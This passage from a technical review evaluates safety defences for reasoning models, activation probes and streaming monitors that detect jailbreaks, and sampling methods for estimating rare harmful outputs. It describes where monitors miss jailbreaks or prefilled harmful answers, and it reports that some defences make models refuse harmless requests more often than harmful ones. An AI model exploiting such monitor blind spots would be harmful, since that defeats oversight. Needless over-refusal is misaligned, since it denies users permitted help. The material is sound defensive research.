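The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it refused. The harmless requests come from tests of over-refusal, so refusal rates for everyday questions would be much lower.

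| Model | No defence | SafePath | SafeRemind | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.1 / 6.0 | 31.8 / 13.5 | 19.2 / 11.0 | 13.1 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 29.4 / 21.2 | 69.3 / 49.1 | 67.5 / 44.9 | 62.0 / 43.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 52.7 / 38.5 | 68.1 / 71.9 | 66.7 / 70.4 | 67.3 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 73.5 / 44.9 | 77.5 / 48.8 | 78.7 / 49.2 | 70.2 / 42.7 |

No method reduced both kinds of failure on any model. Ri and colleagues conclude that these defences mostly increase refusals without making models better at judging requests. The clearest case is Phi-4-Reasoning, which refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones with each of the three defences.

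The conclusion is too harsh for Olmo. Without a defence, its odds of refusing were 1.5 times as high for harmful requests as for harmless ones. With SafeRemind, they were 2.5 times as high, so the model became better at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the same ratio fell from 1.8 to 0.8.

These tests used a modified version of SafeRemind. It acted when entropy fell well below its average over the previous ten tokens, instead of below a fixed threshold at the end of a paragraph, and it could interrupt up to three times. Most importantly, its reminder was only a question about whether the request involved potentially harmful content, without the original's list of things to refuse. Since the reminder's wording matters so much, the small effect on Qwen3-8B doesn't contradict the large gains that Kim and colleagues measured on other models. Over-refusal increased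 in both studies.

The timing of a reminder within the reasoning again seems to have mattered little. On Olmo, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, SafePath's one sentence at the start worked about as well as SafeRemind's carefully timed reminders, and on Qwen3-8B SafePath prevented more harmful answers.

PSR's results are harder to explain. Ri and colleagues allowed four rounds of checking per prompt. If every check counts as a round, PSR covered only the first 128 tokens of reasoning, which could be why it had no effect on Qwen3-8B. Yet it affected Phi-4-Reasoning almost exactly as much as the two methods that insert text. Running Phi-4-Reasoning in the same software with the interventions switched off would show whether something else in the set-up made it refuse more.

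Ri and colleagues also recounted how often the reasoning switched between refusal and compliance. With SafeRemind, Olmo's average fell from 1.43 to 0.30 switches per response. Switches that measurably changed the outcome also became rarer. They take this as a sign that the defences suppress deliberation instead of encouraging it. But a model that judges a request correctly at the outset doesn't need to switch, so the count is a poor measure of how well it reasons.

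None of the six methods that retrain the model reduced both failures either, though some changed behaviour far more. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe responses, raised Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 13.1% to 69.1%, but also raised its refusals of harmless ones from 6.0% to 44.6%. STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples of safety reasoning from elsewhere, cut GPT-OSS-20B's refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8%, but also cut its refusals of harmful ones from 73.5% to 28.3%.

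## Monitoring and testing at the decisive points

A monitor checks a response as the model writes it and stops the response if it looks unsafe. If a few tokens decide the outcome, the natural place to check is just after them.

Token effects measure how much a monitor could gain at the decisive points. Suppose a perfect monitor reported the safety probability V_t after each token t. Its average squared error against the final label would be E[V_t(1 − V_t)], and each new token would reduce this error by the average squared effect at its position. In the earlier example of a reply that begins with "I" or "Sure", the error falls from 0.092 before the first word to 0.030 after it.

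Real monitors have to estimate V from the text or the model's activations, and an outcome may be easiest to detect somewhere other than where it is settled.

### The last token of the prompt

The monitor that needs the least compute checks once, before the response begins, using a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, trained such probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. The table shows the percentage of prompts flagged by each probe and by a second detector that covers the user's whole message.

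| Model | Plain harmful prompts, probe | Jailbreaks, probe | Harmless XSTest prompts, probe | Jailbreaks, whole message | Harmless XSTest prompts, whole message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The probes missed between 13% and 36% of the jailbreaks. Making them 16 times wider slightly improved the Llama and Mistral probes but made the OLMo probe worse, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain the misses.

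Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the prompt. In the missed jailbreaks where the original request could be located, the probe always flagged the request itself, but its score had fallen by the last token. These cases made up only 35% to 55% of the misses. The probe also flagged at least one token in every harmless XSTest prompt, so a flag on the request means little.

The second detector uses the order of the activations. It compares their path through the message with typical paths for harmful and harmless prompts:

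score = (1/T) × [ln p(path | harmful) − ln p(path | harmless)]

Here T is the number of tokens. This detector caught at least 90% of the jailbreaks that each probe missed, with fewer false alarms. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished monitor. Testing it on harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates would show whether it detects the harmful request or only the template.

Like a probe at the start of the reasoning, a monitor at this position can't predict the random draws still to come.

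### Repeating the start of the turn

A monitor can also check a response while the model is writing it. The simplest way is to read the activations at the latest token, but Zhang and colleagues found that their method, Any-Depth Alignment, works better. Partway through the response, it inserts a second assistant header (the few special tokens that chat software places just before the model's reply) and reads the activations there. This happens on a side branch that the user never sees.

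They trained probes on 30,000 conversations, a third of them harmful, with a check every 25 tokens. On new conversations, the header probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families, and were consistently more accurate than probes on the latest written token. Probing any header token worked better than probing an ordinary token such as a line break.

A plausible reason is that activations at the latest token mostly serve to predict the next word, which may be an ordinary word even in a dangerous answer. At the header, the model predicts how a new reply would begin, and safety training has its largest effect on that prediction. The method can therefore create a decisive position wherever a check is needed, without having to find one in the response.

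In a second version, the model writes up to 20 tokens after the inserted header, and the software stops the response if those tokens contain a refusal. This version doesn't need a probe or access to activations. With harmful openings of up to 500 tokens, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%.

The table compares both versions with other defences on Gemma-2-9B, after Zhang and colleagues supplied 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The first column of figures averages results across four sets of harmful requests. The other two columns show refusals or false alarms on harmless prompts. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are separate models that read the text.

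| Method | Harmful answers stopped (%) | XSTest (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.4 | 14.0 | 0.2 |
| Recovery training | 55.6 | 12.8 | 0.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 93.4 | 1.3 | 13.2 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 98.0 | 8.6 | 3.1 |
| Inserted header, model writes | 87.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Inserted header, probe | 99.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The probe did best overall, and it also stopped nearly all harmful answers in the other open models, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. But its 0.4% false-alarm rate on XSTest doesn't include the 14% of prompts that the model refused without any monitor, and the probe can't undo those refusals.

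The probe also needs little extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Checking a 10,000-token response took about 25 milliseconds, compared with nearly 500 for a separate classifier.

These results show that the probe can detect harm in text that has already been written, which is easier than predicting it. The activations for harmful and harmless conversations overlapped immediately after the prompt and separated only as the response grew. The probe is therefore weakest at the opening words, where refusals are often decided, and some harmful text may reach the user before the probe detects it.

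### Unlikely words and likelihood ratios

Other monitors use the probabilities of the tokens in the response. Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, propose one that needs only the first ten tokens. Despite the title, it measures surprisal:

score = Σ w_i × (−ln p(token i))

The weights w_i add up to 1, and a token's weight depends on how much deleting the token changes the meaning of its sentence. The monitor flags responses whose score exceeds a threshold.

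Successful jailbreaks produced higher scores than either harmless requests or plain harmful ones. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that refusals are more predictable than harmful answers. However, some attacks insert random colour names into the prompt, which might make the response harder to predict even when the request is harmless. Testing harmless requests with the same insertions would show whether the insertions alone raise the scores.

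The weights can also hide a pivotal token. Suppose a reply begins with "Sure", which had a probability of 0.03, and continues with nine tokens that each have a surprisal of 0.1 nats. With equal weights, the score is 0.44. But deleting "Sure" hardly changes the meaning of a sentence, so its weight might be only 0.02, which lowers the score to 0.17.

Li and colleagues tested a detector based on their theory of critical windows. It compares how common a text is among harmful responses and among safe ones, which they approximated with two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the original and one retrained not to refuse:

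score = ln p_retrained(response) − ln p_original(response)

With its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the detector caught 3% to 10% of successful jailbreaks for five of the seven kinds of attack and none for the other two. A classifier trained on activations caught between 66% and 100%. Even a threshold on the original model's log-probability alone did better than the ratio-based detector on six of the seven kinds of attack.

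Li and colleagues suggest that the retrained model was a poor stand-in for the original model's harmful behavior. A more basic problem is probably that when a jailbreak succeeds, the original model also gives the harmful text a high probability. The two models then assign it similar probabilities, so the score stays close to zero.

### Reading the whole response

Separate classifiers can read all of the text, wherever the decisive tokens are. The largest model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, with 8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 83.9 on seven English sets of responses. F1 combines the share of harmful responses caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. On a set that included reasoning, the model scored 84.0 and the older Llama Guard 3 scored 72.0. The average is slightly inflated because it uses the better of two strictness settings for each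 set. Scores on individual sets ranged from about 70 to 94, partly because the sets define harm differently.

These figures are for finished responses. Qwen3Guard also has a streaming version that gives a new verdict after every token, based on all the text so far (*SalamahBench*, 2026). *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares streaming monitors and counts a response as unsafe if the monitor raises an alarm at any token.

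That rule makes false alarms accumulate. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless 300-token response checked at every token has a 26% chance of at least one. Checking every 25 tokens reduces this to 1.2%. Real checks overlap heavily, so the difference would be smaller. The problem can still be serious, as it was with Doda's probes.

This is a better argument for checking at a few positions than the claim that a few tokens decide the outcome. The checks should still cover the whole response. A monitor that checks only the opening would miss a wrong dose in the third sentence, while one that checks all the text so far every 25 tokens could catch it soon after the model writes it, if the monitor can recognise the error.

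### What repeated sampling finds

Testing before release has the opposite problem, because a tester has to find harmful responses that the model seldom writes. Suppose a prompt gets a harmful response 1% of the time. A test with one sample finds it 1% of the time, but if users send the prompt 500 times, the chance of at least one harmful response is

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%

If one response in 100 is unsafe, a tester would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one. At a rate of one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000.

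In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of requests under greedy decoding, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B looked at least as safe as Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000.

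Some of these rare failures may be the judge's mistakes. If a judge randomly mislabels one in 10,000 safe responses as harmful, 63% of prompts that produce only safe responses will still get at least one harmful label in 10,000 samples. Someone should read the flagged responses before treating such low rates as real.

### Sampling from a known branch

Pivotal tokens offer a shortcut. Suppose a model opens its reply to some request with "Sure" 1% of the time. The tester can read this probability directly from the next-token distribution, without any sampling, and then sample 100 continuations that start with "Sure". If 90 of them are harmful, this branch contributes

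0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

to the overall rate of harmful responses. The standard error is 0.01 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 0.0003. Ordinary sampling would need about 99,000 responses to measure a rate of 0.009 as precisely.

The saving applies only to the branch the tester thought of. The full rate is 0.009 + 0.99h, where h is the rate among replies that begin in any other way. If 100 of those replies are all safe, h could still be as high as 0.03, which would make the full rate about 0.038, with three-quarters of the harm coming from branches nobody identified.

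Importance sampling extends the shortcut to many branches at once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* alters a model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, samples responses x from this unsafe version, and calculates

estimated rate = average of harm(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where harm(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the response's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe one. The method can also use the unsafe version for only the first tokens and let the original model write the rest, a choice that suits responses decided at the opening. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

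The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can miss a branch. Suppose the original model writes one kind of harmful response once in 1,000 times, and the unsafe version writes it once in 100,000. A run of 1,000 samples from the unsafe version will miss it 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, a single such response adds 0.1 to the estimate, 100 times too much. We should therefore be sceptical of the smallest figures in the study, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4. The harmful responses sampled in those cases were very unlikely under the original model, but the run may have missed more common kinds.

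### Keeping the other branches in the sample

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid using an unsafe model. Their method works as follows:

1. The original model starts many responses, each with the same weight, and pauses at a checkpoint.
2. The software groups the partial responses, ideally by how likely they are to end in harm.
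3. It copies responses in small groups and drops some from large ones, so that each group has about the same number. It adjusts the weights so that each group's total stays the same.
4. The model continues all of them to the next checkpoint, and the process repeats.
5. At the end, the weights of the harmful responses add up to the estimated rate.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial responses begin with "Sure". The software turns these into 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and keeps 500 of the others, each with a weight of 0.00198. If 450 of the "Sure" copies end in harm, they add 0.009 to the estimated probability of harm, as before. But half the samples still have other openings, so the method can also find harm there.

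The estimate is correct on average with any grouping of the responses, but good groups make it more precise. Grouping responses by their safety probability is ideal, so better predictions of V would directly improve testing. Liu and colleagues grouped responses by the model's activations at first, then by a harm score once there was more text to judge.

One study estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to prompts from three categories, using 1,024 samples per run. Its method had average errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for importance sampling. The study measured these errors against rates from 10,000 ordinary samples. For the rarest category, those samples included only about 25 harmful responses, so the reference rate has a standard error of about 20%.

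The gains can be modest. On a task where a small model wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries, the best version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the harm score throughout was less efficient than ordinary sampling, probably because it is hard to predict a story's ending from its opening.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues took samples aimed at very toxic stories, then widened the definition of toxic to include milder ones. Importance sampling and a related method underestimated the rate under the wider definition by 58% and 61%, because they had concentrated on very toxic stories. The new method's errors were between 1% and 14%.

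### Forecasting failures after release

All these methods estimate the risk of one prompt at a time, but users send many different prompts, and small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate of harmful responses rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

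*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes estimating the probability of a particular rare event from forecasting when rare failures will appear at scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, take the second approach. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing a certain behaviour, and transform it into a score:

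ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The scores of the riskiest prompts tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have a failure probability p of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% at least one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies the riskiest prompt's −ln p by two-thirds. Its forecast p is about 0.2% among 10,000 prompts and 1.7% among 100,000, even though the test may not have produced a single failure.

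Once developers have a forecast for each prompt's probability p_i, the chance of at least one failure when each prompt gets one response is

1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. A developer could use these forecasts to tell that a failure is likely, but not to estimate the failure rate reliably.

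Most of these experiments defined p as the probability of one fixed harmful text, because a model can calculate this in a single pass. Like sampling from a known branch, this measure misses cases where the model gives the same dangerous information in other words. The forecasts also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, so they don't cover new kinds of requests that appear only after release.
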